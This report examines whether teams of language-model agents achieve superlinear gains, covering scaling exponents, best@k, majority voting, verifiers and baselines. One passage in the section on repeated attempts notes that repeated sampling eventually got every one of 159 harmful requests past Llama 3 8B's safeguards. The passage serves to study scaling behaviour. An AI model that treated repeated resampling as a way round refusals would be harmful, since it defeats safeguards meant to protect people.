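# Superlinear Gains from Combining Language Model Agents: Evidence and Measurement

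## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that generates text. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running code, searching the web or editing files, and respond to the results. Researchers and companies now assign several agents, sometimes a hundred, to a single task in the hope that the group's achievements will grow faster than its size. Could ten agents achieve more than ten times as much as one? Published results are hard to compare on this point. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) complain that some papers report that ten agents helped and others that they did not, with no common scale for comparing them. The answer depends largely on how one measures achievement and the resources used.

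### Agents, tokens and context windows

Willison, a programmer who blogs about software, defines an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request for an action, such as running a test. The software around the model, usually called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. An agent fixing a bug might open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message and change a different line. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, steps or money.

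Models read and write text in tokens, each of which can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. A model receives input tokens and generates output tokens. Output tokens include the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Users pay for this reasoning but do not see it, so a one-line reply can be expensive. In this report, "compute" means the processing used for a task. Researchers usually measure it in output tokens or dollars, and sometimes in agent-hours.

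The context window is all the text that a model can draw on while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The largest windows on Anthropic's models hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. An agent uses up this space quickly, because every file it opens and every error log it reads takes up room. Accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, a decline that engineers call context rot. When the window is nearly full, the software can have the model summarise everything so far and continue from the summary. This step, called compaction, lets an agent keep working past the limit of its window. After enough hours, a single agent is therefore working partly from summaries of its own earlier work, and Anthropic's *How context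 affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that these may drop details.

### A team, and one agent run for longer

A team is several agents working on one task, whether or not they communicate. Each has its own context window, so what one agent reads reaches another only through some channel between them, which can be quite simple. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a setup in which a lead agent writes tasks onto a shared list, the other agents claim them, and a lock on the list stops two agents from taking the same task. Each agent also has a file that serves as its mailbox for messages. Other teams have no lead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave ten agents a common forum, with no roles or assigned work.

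Extra compute can also go to one agent that runs for longer. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, compare this option with two others, independent attempts and a divided task. In a long run, every step can build on all the steps before it, but the context window fills up and the agent follows a single approach, which may be wrong. Independent attempts start fresh each time but repeat one another's work. Dividing the task gives each part a fresh context window, but combining the parts has coordination costs, which are the tokens and time it takes and the errors it introduces.

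Dividing the work is only one of the ways to combine agents. Five have drawn enough study to compare:

- In independent attempts, several agents do the same task without contact, and a vote or a check picks the answer. A homeowner who asks three plumbers separately what is wrong with the boiler, and believes the majority, is doing the same.
- In debate, agents answer, read one another's answers and answer again, much as a jury deliberates.
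- Under division of labour each agent takes a different part of the job, like removal men who take a room each.
- Step-by-step voting breaks a long task into small steps and has several agents vote on every step before anyone goes on. Bank tellers do this when two of them count each bundle of notes and agree on the total before they open the next.
- When agents share discoveries, they all search for the same thing and pass on what they find while the search is still going. A mountain rescue party with radios works this way.

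Several of these methods rely on a verifier, meaning a test, scorer or proof checker that tells better solutions from worse ones. For example, a stopwatch is a verifier for a program that has to run fast. With a good verifier, a system can make a hundred attempts and keep the best one without anyone having to judge them. Without one, choosing the best attempt is a separate problem, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Verifiers also matter while agents are still working. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) suspect that some earlier teams did badly because their agents could not rank one another's solutions and so dropped strong ones for weak ones.

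### Two intuitions

People bring opposite expectations to this question, and one of them comes from human history. Anthropic's 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* argues that individual humans have become somewhat more intelligent over 100,000 years, while human societies have become "exponentially more capable" through collective intelligence and coordination. It argues that groups of agents should likewise outdo single ones. The analogy is appealing but loose, because societies also gained people, tools and written records over that time, and their history does not isolate what coordination contributed.

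The opposite expectation comes from software engineering. Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, added programmers when it fell behind schedule, and came to believe that they had delayed it further. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he stated the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, experienced colleagues have to stop their own work to teach them, and there are more people to keep informed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) opens with Brooks's rule.

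Agents have versions of all these problems. A new agent starts with an empty context window and has to read to catch up on the work. Anthropic found that early versions of its research system sometimes launched 50 agents for a simple query, and that agents sometimes distracted one another with constant updates. On one question about the semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

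### What "superlinear" has to mean

A gain is superlinear when a result grows by a larger factor than the input that produced it. If R(1) is what one agent achieves and R(N) is what a team of N achieves, the team's gain is superlinear in agents when R(N) is greater than N × R(1). Over a range of team sizes, the equivalent test is whether the slope of log result against log input is above 1. R could be the number of tasks solved, a score, a speed or the length of task that the team can manage. Tokens, dollars and hours are also reasonable choices of input. A claim of superlinear gain can be checked only if it specifies both the result and the input.

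A case from Park and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They ran agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small grid games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Newer models now do well at these games, but they deliberately used an older one to leave room for a team to show a difference. One agent alone finished a game in about 0.5% of attempts. Five agents that shared notes in a common folder finished one in 8.0% of runs, sixteen times as often with five times the agents. The gain is also superlinear in output tokens, because the team used close to ten times as many as one agent, or nearly twice as many as five separate agents would.

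By contrast, the benchmark's official score grew sublinearly on the same set of games. This score, which rewards a player for clearing levels in few moves by human standards, rose from 3.8% for a single agent to 13.6% for the best member of the five-agent team, a factor of 3.6 for five times the agents. The sixteenfold figure is also based on only eight wins in 1,600 solo attempts, and six of those wins were on a single game.

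### Speed and capability

"More than one agent achieves" can mean the same work done sooner, or work that one agent would not have done at all. To measure the first, Mieczkowski and colleagues use speedup, the standard measure from computing. It is T(1)/T(N), the time one agent needs for a job divided by the time N agents need for the same job. We would expect this ratio not to exceed N, because one agent could in principle do each of the N parts in turn. If five agents finish a job in two hours, one agent could finish it in ten. This argument can fail for language model agents because a single agent's context window keeps filling as it works through all five parts, which may make its work on the later parts slower or worse. A study of pure speed that reports a ratio above N would need to show that this had happened.

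A gain in capability may be impossible to express as a speedup, because a single agent may never finish the task. On LP85, one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, Park and colleagues saw no wins in 64 solo attempts, while teams of five won 65% of their 20 runs. There is therefore no T(1) from which to calculate a speedup, and a ratio of success rates would have a denominator of zero. By the usual 95% bound, a lone agent's true success rate could still be as high as 4 or 5%. At that rate, at least one of five independent agents would win about a fifth of the time, well below the teams' 65%. Longer solo runs did not close the gap either. With five times the usual allowance of moves, a single agent peaked at 10% on the levels of LP85, while the team was still at 90% at level 5.

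A team of agents can be more capable than a single agent but slower. Samway and colleagues tested teams on ProgramBench, where agents get a program they can run but not read, and have to write a new one that behaves the same way. The teams scored higher than the solo agent but took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long.

### Why compute is the main rival explanation

When a team does better than one agent, the simplest explanation is that it used more tokens. Ten agents that each work as long as a single agent use about ten times as many tokens, plus those needed to read one another's messages. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent that a team's token use is "roughly proportional to team size". In Samway and colleagues' tests, teams that chose their own size, typically four or five workers under a lead, cost three to seven times as much as the solo agent. Proportional token use is the sensible starting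 assumption, although a team that finds the answer early can stop early and use less.

In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent with several helpers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic writes that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem", and reports that token use by itself accounted for 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find obscure facts on the web. A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team used about 15 times as many. Those averages do not come from the internal test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a bit less than double the score for nearly four times the tokens, which may well be worth paying for but is far from superlinear.

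A method can also use extra compute that is easy to overlook. In a debate, every agent answers a second time, which may help regardless of what the agent has just read. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this by giving each agent its own earlier answer instead of its peers' answers. Answering again in this way raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and real debate scored within 3 points of that control. Without the control, researchers would have credited the whole improvement to the discussion. The tests used mostly small models, on maths and multiple-choice questions.

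A fair comparison gives a single agent as much compute as the team, and some teams still do better. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, Wang and colleagues found that one agent averaged 52.0 after 6 hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared a forum for 6 hours used as much compute as the 12-hour run and raised the average by 5.4 points. The pair therefore made better use of the same compute, but doubling the number of agents improved the score by only about a tenth.

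## How the choice of measure can create or hide a superlinear gain

When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of agents on their machine-learning task, the score rose by about a tenth. The scaling exponent expresses the strength of such a response as one number. If Y is the result and X is the input, the exponent is

β = d log Y / d log X

The exponent β is the slope of the curve on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Doubling the input doubles the result when β = 1, quadruples it when β = 2, and multiplies it by about 1.4 when β = 0.5. Between two measurements, β equals the log of the result's growth factor divided by the log of the input's growth factor. If doubling the number of agents raises the result by 10%, β is log 1.1 / log 2, or about 0.14.

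### One result, four inputs

Suppose that one agent fixes 10 bugs and a team of four fixes 48. The result grew 4.8-fold and the number of agents fourfold, so the exponent is log 4.8 / log 4 = 1.13, which is superlinear. But the four agents also wrote messages to one another and paid to read them, and the job took somewhat longer. With some invented figures for those costs, the same 48 bugs give four different exponents:

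| Input | One agent | Team of four | Growth factor | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.13 |
| Output tokens | 1 million | 6 million | 6 | 0.88 |
| Dollars | 20 | 140 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Hours | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.87 |

This team should suit someone with a deadline well, but someone with a fixed budget would do better to run single agents on separate projects.

Real teams show the same split. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in teams where a lead agent, which they call the CEO, hires up to eight specialists. On their version of the BrowseComp search test, the team with eight specialists scored 28.0% and a single agent 19.3%. The team finished sooner than the single agent but wrote at least four times as many output tokens. The exponent in tokens is therefore at most 0.27. In hours there is no sensible exponent at all, because the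 result went up while the input went down. (The times are estimates, which they calculated from logs at fixed reading and writing speeds to remove delays from busy servers.)

The choice of which result to measure matters just as much. Zarov and colleagues used one set of training runs to fit exponents against the number of specialists. They got 0.41 for lines of code, 1.02 for pairs of agents that exchanged direct messages, and 1.13 for reads of the team's shared archive. Only the archive reads are clearly superlinear, and they look more like a coordination cost than an achievement. The researchers acknowledge that lines of code are also a poor measure of achievement.

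Even the 0.41 depends on which agents are counted. The fit leaves out the CEO, so going from one specialist to two counts as a doubling, even though the whole team has only grown from two agents to three. Zarov and colleagues point out that this way of counting would give an exponent of about 0.73 if output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team.

Swapping a graph's axes or transforming the score also changes the exponent. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) does this with OpenAI's 2020 results on training language models, where halving the test loss, a measure of prediction error, took about a million times the compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, then accuracy grows as the 0.05th power of compute, which is the same as saying that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Squaring a score doubles its exponent, and some benchmarks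 include a square in their scoring. For each level of an ARC-AGI-3 game, the official score squares the ratio of human moves to the player's moves, so a player that halves its moves gets four times the score, up to a cap.

Studies of human teams disagree about whether output grows superlinearly with team size. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum* (2014) reported that production in open-source software projects grows superlinearly with the number of contributors. Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, recount that another group then found the opposite and cited the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann's finding that people tend to become less productive as their group grows. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a superlinear effect that began to weaken once teams passed ten members. An exponent is therefore supported only for the team sizes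 measured, and extending it from five agents to five hundred is a guess.

### Ceilings

If one agent gets 60% of its answers right, a perfect team would be only 1.67 times as accurate, so even a flawless pair of agents would look sublinear when measured by accuracy. In general, if one agent succeeds with probability p, a team of N can do more than N times as well only when p is below 1/N. A team of five can therefore show a superlinear gain only on tasks that one agent solves less than 20% of the time, and a team of a hundred only on tasks that one agent solves less than 1% of the time.

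This makes some negative findings hard to interpret. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that coordination brings diminishing returns once a single agent's performance passes a certain level. Strong agents may well benefit less from working with others, but a score with a maximum would produce some of that pattern on its own. A task with a fixed end point can have a similar effect. In the Avalon runs, lines of code grew with an exponent of 0.31 on tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification and 0.66 on open-ended ones, perhaps because a team has no more code to write once it finishes a task such as rewriting a software library.

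Bertalanič and Fortuna define effective team size as the number of independent agents that would carry as much information as the actual team. Their formula is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers, so effective team size can't exceed N unless ρ is negative. When fitting their curves, they also set superlinear growth aside as "empirically irrelevant". That is reasonable in a study of redundancy, but it means that their fits can't be evidence against superlinear gains.

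Several other measures leave more room at the top. Take a team of five that raises accuracy from 60% to 90%:

- The odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, go from 1.5 to 9. That is a sixfold rise with five times the agents.
- The team removes 75% of the remaining errors. This is handy for comparing tasks with different starting points, but it stops at 100%, so it has no natural superlinear range either.
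- On a task with stages, one can record the hardest level reached. On several ARC-AGI-3 games that no team ever finished, Park and colleagues found that teams of five still got roughly a level further than the best of five independent agents. Level six isn't twice level three, though, so ratios of levels mean little.
- The independent-agent equivalent, K*, is the number of independent agents whose best result matches the team's. In symbols, best@K* = team@k.

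A superlinear gain in odds is not evidence of teamwork, because independent attempts also produce one. If one agent's odds of being right are o, then N independent attempts, with a perfect check to pick out a right answer, have odds of (1 + o)^N − 1. For N > 1, this is always more than N × o. For example, if each agent is right 60% of the time, five independent attempts include a right answer 99% of the time, and the odds rise about 64-fold without any agent seeing another's work.

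K* avoids this problem by measuring a team's performance as the number of independent agents that would match it. If all questions are equally hard and a check always recognises a right answer, K independent agents all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. A team that succeeds with probability q then has K* = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p). For the team above, this is log 0.1 / log 0.4, so its five agents did as well as about 2.5 independent ones, despite the sixfold rise in odds.

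K independent agents can never succeed more than K times as often as one, because their combined success rate is at most the sum of their individual rates. So if a team's success rate really grows faster than its number of agents, independent attempts with the same resources per agent can't explain the gain, and K* must be larger than the team. Park and colleagues report this for ARC-AGI-3, with a K* of 13 for teams of three and 33 for teams of five.

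The simple formula for K* fails when some questions are much harder than others. If an agent always solves the same 60 questions out of 100 and never solves the other 40, no number of copies will get past 60, so a team that reaches 90 has an infinite K*. Real agents are partway towards this extreme. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 13 fairly small models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a single attempt was right 34.3% of the time on average. Thirty attempts included a right answer on only 54.4% of problems, though they would almost always have included one if all the problems had been equally hard. Researchers therefore have to estimate K* from actual solo runs, and they need more than K* of them.

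### All-or-nothing scores

A score with a threshold can turn a modest improvement into a superlinear one. Suppose a task has ten independent stages and counts as solved only if the agent passes all of them. An agent that passes each stage with probability 0.70 solves the task 2.8% of the time (0.70^10). A team of five that passes each stage with probability 0.85 solves it 19.7% of the time, seven times as often with five times the agents. Yet the team's success rate on any one stage is only 21% higher. The exponent for the whole task is ten times the exponent for a stage, 1.2 compared with 0.12.

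The choice between the two figures depends on what the work is for. A bridge that is nine-tenths finished is unusable, so it makes sense to count only full success. Ten translated letters with one missing still have most of their value, so the score per letter is more informative.

A small advantage at each stage also looks larger later in a task. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, teams of five got within five levels of the end 1.2 times as often as the best of five independent agents, and finished the game 3.6 times as often. Park and colleagues conclude that communication helps most where the task is hardest. That may be true, but the widening gap alone doesn't establish it, because a constant advantage on every level would also produce one.

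Small samples make the effect worse. An agent that solves a task 2.8% of the time has a 56% chance of failing 20 runs in a row. As with LP85, a lack of solo wins therefore doesn't prove that a single agent can't solve the task.

### The argument over "emergent" abilities

Machine-learning researchers have studied a version of this problem for several years. In the early 2020s they noticed that language models seemed to acquire certain skills suddenly as they got larger, with small models scoring near zero and large ones doing well. They called these skills emergent abilities.

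Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability roughly p^L. For long answers, this stays close to zero and then climbs steeply, even while p improves smoothly. They tested the idea on arithmetic problems with models from the GPT-3 family. With exact-match scoring, the ability to produce four- and five-digit answers seemed to appear abruptly as the models got larger. When they counted wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was gradual. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. In image models, they produced sudden "abilities" by adding a threshold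 to a smooth score.

Schaeffer and colleagues said that real jumps might still exist, and later work has found good candidates. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer and still found a tipping point once the training loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those that still jump after a change of metric. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues repeatedly tested a model during its training, using questions where a tempting pattern in the examples leads to a wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 81% to zero and recovered to 82% within a short stretch of training. They also saw such swings with continuous scores.

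The most useful of these results for anyone testing teams comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). They trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting point, and the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. The clusters remained under a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the share of successes mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could easily have seen a failure at one size and a success at the next, and reported a sudden jump in ability.

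The choice of metric explains many sudden jumps, but not all of them. A team's results could also fall into two clusters across repeated runs, for example if one early discovery decides whether the whole run succeeds. One run per team size would then provide almost no evidence for an exponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the metric, prompt or subset of tasks changes, and if someone can identify a mechanism. The same checks would apply equally well to claims about teams.

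### Better than what?

The last choice is the baseline. In an invented example, a team of three different agents solves 24 out of 100 hard tasks, while its members solve 4, 6 and 11 when working alone.

| Baseline | Tasks solved | The team's 24 as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Average member, alone | 7 | 3.4 |
| Best member, alone | 11 | 2.2 |
| Best member with the whole team's budget | 20 | 1.2 |
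| best@3: three separate runs of the best member, with a check | 26 | 0.9 |
| Perfect selector among the members' answers | 29 | 0.8 |

Three agents achieved 3.4 times as much as the average member, so the gain is superlinear when R(1) is the average member's result, but it is sublinear when R(1) is the best member's. The team used its budget better than one agent working for longer, but worse than three agents that never communicated. The perfect selector is a hypothetical judge that picks a right answer whenever any member proposed one during the teamwork. It would have kept five right answers that the team discarded.

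The first two baselines are nearly the same for identical agents but can differ widely for mixed teams. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of different models did much better than their average member on maths and multiple-choice questions, but no better than their strongest member. A team can also fall far short of a perfect selector. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of thirty agents make rough numerical estimates, at least one agent came within a factor of ten of the truth on 57.3% of questions, but the team's averaged estimate did so on only 33.4%.

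Zarov and colleagues ran most of these comparisons on one model, and the ranking changed with the task. On their search test, the eight-specialist team scored 28.0%, beating a single agent that had to write as many tokens as the team (20.7%) but losing to eight independent agents whose answers went to a selector (35.8%). On JobBench, a test of professional work, the team scored 37.0%, the long-running single agent 33.0% and the independent agents 25.2%. They also found that two other models, working alone, did better in an ordinary coding tool than in the software built for teams. Testing a single agent in team software can therefore weaken the baseline and make the team's gain look larger.

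### What a claim has to state

Anyone claiming a superlinear gain has to state the result, the input, and any threshold or maximum in the score. They also have to describe the baseline, including its harness and budget, and give the range of team sizes, the number of runs at each size, and how much the results varied between runs. If something picks the best answer, they have to say what picks it and whether the baseline used the same selection method.

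A complete claim fits in a few lines. For the invented bug-fixing team, it might read as follows. Over 30 runs each, four agents with a shared message board fixed an average of 48 bugs (95% interval 44 to 52), and one agent of the same model, in its usual harness, fixed an average of 10 (9 to 11). Fixes were checked with a test suite that none of the agents could see. Four agents working separately fixed 31 different bugs between them. Between one agent and four, the exponent for bugs fixed was 1.13 in agents and 0.88 in output tokens.

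## Independent attempts combined by a vote or a check

Independent attempts are the simplest way to combine agents and the natural baseline for teams that communicate. Many of the studies below use a simplified version, in which a model gives N separate answers without tools, but the same arithmetic applies.

### At least one success in N attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

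P(N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one of N independent attempts is right can't exceed Np, where p is the chance that a single attempt is right. The k-th attempt makes a difference only if the k − 1 attempts before it all failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^(k−1), which is at most p. N attempts therefore add at most Np. The bound holds for every problem, so it also holds for the average over a benchmark. It applies to any method of choosing the final answer, because neither a vote nor a check can pick a right answer that no agent gave. Solve rate therefore can't grow superlinearly with the number of independent attempts.

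Gains from independent attempts can be close to linear when success is rare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten succeeds 9.6% of the time, almost ten times as often as a single attempt, which is an exponent of 0.98. At least one of a hundred succeeds 63% of the time. The exponent falls to 0.82 between ten and a hundred attempts, and to 0.20 between a hundred and a thousand, because more of the later successes come when the group already has one.

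### Estimating best@k

Researchers could measure best@5 by running many groups of five agents, but a pool of solo runs gives more information for the same money. If n runs on a problem include s successes, the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success is

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Park and colleagues used this formula for ARC-AGI-3. On one game, FT09, a single agent won 6 of 64 runs, and the formula gives 39.9% for best@5. Putting the observed rate of 6/64 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 38.9%. This shortcut is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p adds less to the result than underestimating it by the same amount takes away.

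Across all 25 games, the estimates are 0.5% for one agent, 2.2% for five, 4.7% for thirteen and 8.1% for 33, which gives an overall exponent of about 0.80. The 8.1% figure is very uncertain because, apart from FT09, the pool contains wins on only two games, with one win each. The formula puts best@33 on each of those games at 33/64, or 52%, but a single win in 64 runs is compatible with a true best@33 anywhere from about 1% to 94%. The finding that five communicating agents matched 33 independent ones is therefore much less precise than it looks.

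Good estimates generally require many answers. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) calculated how many are needed to measure accuracy on 100 questions for every k from 1 to 64, to within about 3 percentage points and with 95% confidence for the whole curve. A standard design needs 192,000 answers. Their method, which returns to every question in each round instead of drawing questions at random, needed 79,133.

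### Why the curve for a whole benchmark is smooth

For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but scores on whole benchmarks improve much more slowly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, which means the share solved grew as the number of attempts raised to a power of about 0.64. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of them.

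They also tested an agent on SWE-bench Lite, where the task is to fix real issues in software projects. It solved 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% in 250, for an exponent of 0.23. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Repeated attempts with a cheaper model could save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. The savings came from the difference in price between the models, not from a superlinear return on extra attempts.

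Many of the curves were close to a power law: the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how such a curve can come from problems that each follow the exponential formula. An invented benchmark of three problems shows the idea:

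| Attempts | Easy (p = 0.5) | Hard (p = 0.01) | Very hard (p = 0.0001) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 9.5% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |

Each problem goes from mostly unsolved to almost always solved over a fairly narrow range in the number of attempts, but that range differs from problem to problem. The average across problems therefore rises by 15 to 20 points with every tenfold increase in attempts.

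Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large k and under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of p across problems is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. This means there have to be enough very hard problems. They tested the explanation on 128 maths problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers tried to get past models' safeguards. The exponential formula held for each problem and request. Every request got past the safeguards of one model, Llama 3 8B, within the allowed number of attempts. That model therefore had no very hard cases, and its average curve rose faster than a power law, as the proof predicts.

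Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that differences in problem difficulty can greatly reduce the chance that even a few attempts include a right answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH benchmark problems 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The chance calculated from the measured solve rate for each problem is only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

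### Majority voting and Condorcet's theorem

When a system has no way to check answers, it can submit the most common one. Condorcet's jury theorem describes when this helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an odd number of voters each choose the right one with probability p, independently. Adding voters raises the majority's accuracy towards 100% if p is above ½ and lowers it towards zero if p is below ½.

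To see why, let two more voters join a group of N = 2M − 1. They can change the outcome only if one answer leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. The wrong answer leads by one with probability C(N, M) p^(M−1) (1 − p)^M, and the newcomers overturn it with probability p². The right answer leads by one with probability C(N, M) p^M (1 − p)^(M−1), and they overturn it with probability (1 − p)². The net change in accuracy is

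C(N, M) × [p(1 − p)]^M × (2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above ½ and negative when it is below. For p = 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 1 × 0.24 × 0.2, or 4.8 percentage points. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derive the same expression and use it to study questions of mixed difficulty. The last row below takes the values of p from one of their simulated datasets:

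| Voters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 85% | 98% |
| p = 0.4 | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% of questions with p = 0.85, 40% with p = 0.4 | 67% | 70% | 71% | 70% | 66% | 61% |

In the mixed set, a few voters are enough to get nearly all the easy questions right, but accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling as more voters are added. Overall accuracy peaks at five voters, and 25 voters do slightly worse than one.

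Chen and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 voted on 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, with up to 1,000 calls per claim. On one hard claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so adding votes made the wrong verdict almost certain to win. With more than two options, the right answer only has to be the most common one, so 34% could have been enough if the wrong votes had been spread over several verdicts.

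Even when voting works, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the group's accuracy can only be a small multiple of a single agent's. Agents that make the same errors gain even less, because Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters are independent.

### How far voting goes in practice

In *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early, optimistic case for voting. Each of their "agents" was usually one call to a model. They collected up to 40 answers to each question and took the most common one. Programs rarely match word for word, so for coding tasks they chose the program most similar to the others. Accuracy rose for all three models they tested on all five benchmarks. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, Llama2-13B went from 35% to 59%, compared with 54% for a single answer from the much larger Llama2-70B.

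Token use grew in proportion to the number of agents, so using 40 times as many tokens multiplied accuracy by 1.7, an exponent of 0.14. On the harder MATH benchmark, the same model tripled its accuracy from 3% to 9%, but the exponent was still only 0.30. In a test with made-up arithmetic problems, the gain grew as the numbers got larger, then shrank once the problems became too difficult for the model.

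Later work supports the basic finding but not the title. *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) reports on the same method with up to 25 agents. More agents again helped with maths but did not close the performance gap on inputs designed to mislead the model. Bertalanič and Fortuna list several later studies of multi-agent systems that found diminishing or negative returns. *EMS* (2026) describes a voting system that stops early to save compute. Going from 9 to 13 agents on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, used 29.9% more tokens and improved accuracy by 1.52%.

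### Choosing by a vote or with a verifier

A vote discards any right answer that only a few agents find, and on hard problems right answers are often that rare. Brown and colleagues measured the loss with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. As attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried to pick the right answers with a vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

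Better selection should be possible. In a reading of 105 solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the right answer, over 90% also had sound reasoning, so a good verifier would usually have had sound reasoning to recognise. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can also find right answers that are too rare to win a vote. Formal proofs are the ideal case because a proof checker rejects invalid ones. A system can keep trying until a proof passes, so its chance of success within N attempts is the full 1 − (1 − p)^N.

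### How false positives cap the gain

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer, which is called a false positive. Let τ be the probability that a verifier accepts a right answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random one of the accepted answers, Iyengar shows that its success rate is

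S(N) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which extra attempts do not improve. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows.

A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones limits accuracy to 95% on a problem with p = 0.5. On a problem with p = 0.01, the limit falls to 17% because wrong answers are much more common. A hundred attempts reach that limit, whereas with a perfect verifier they would reach 63%. Only hard tasks have room for large multiples, so the verifier has to be most reliable where the potential gain is largest.

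An answer therefore also deserves less trust if it took many attempts to find. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this for training data in mathematics, showing that when only one attempt in N passes the check, the expected share of false positives rises with N. If the first pass comes on the hundredth attempt, that suggests the problem is hard, and on hard problems a larger share of passing answers are wrong.

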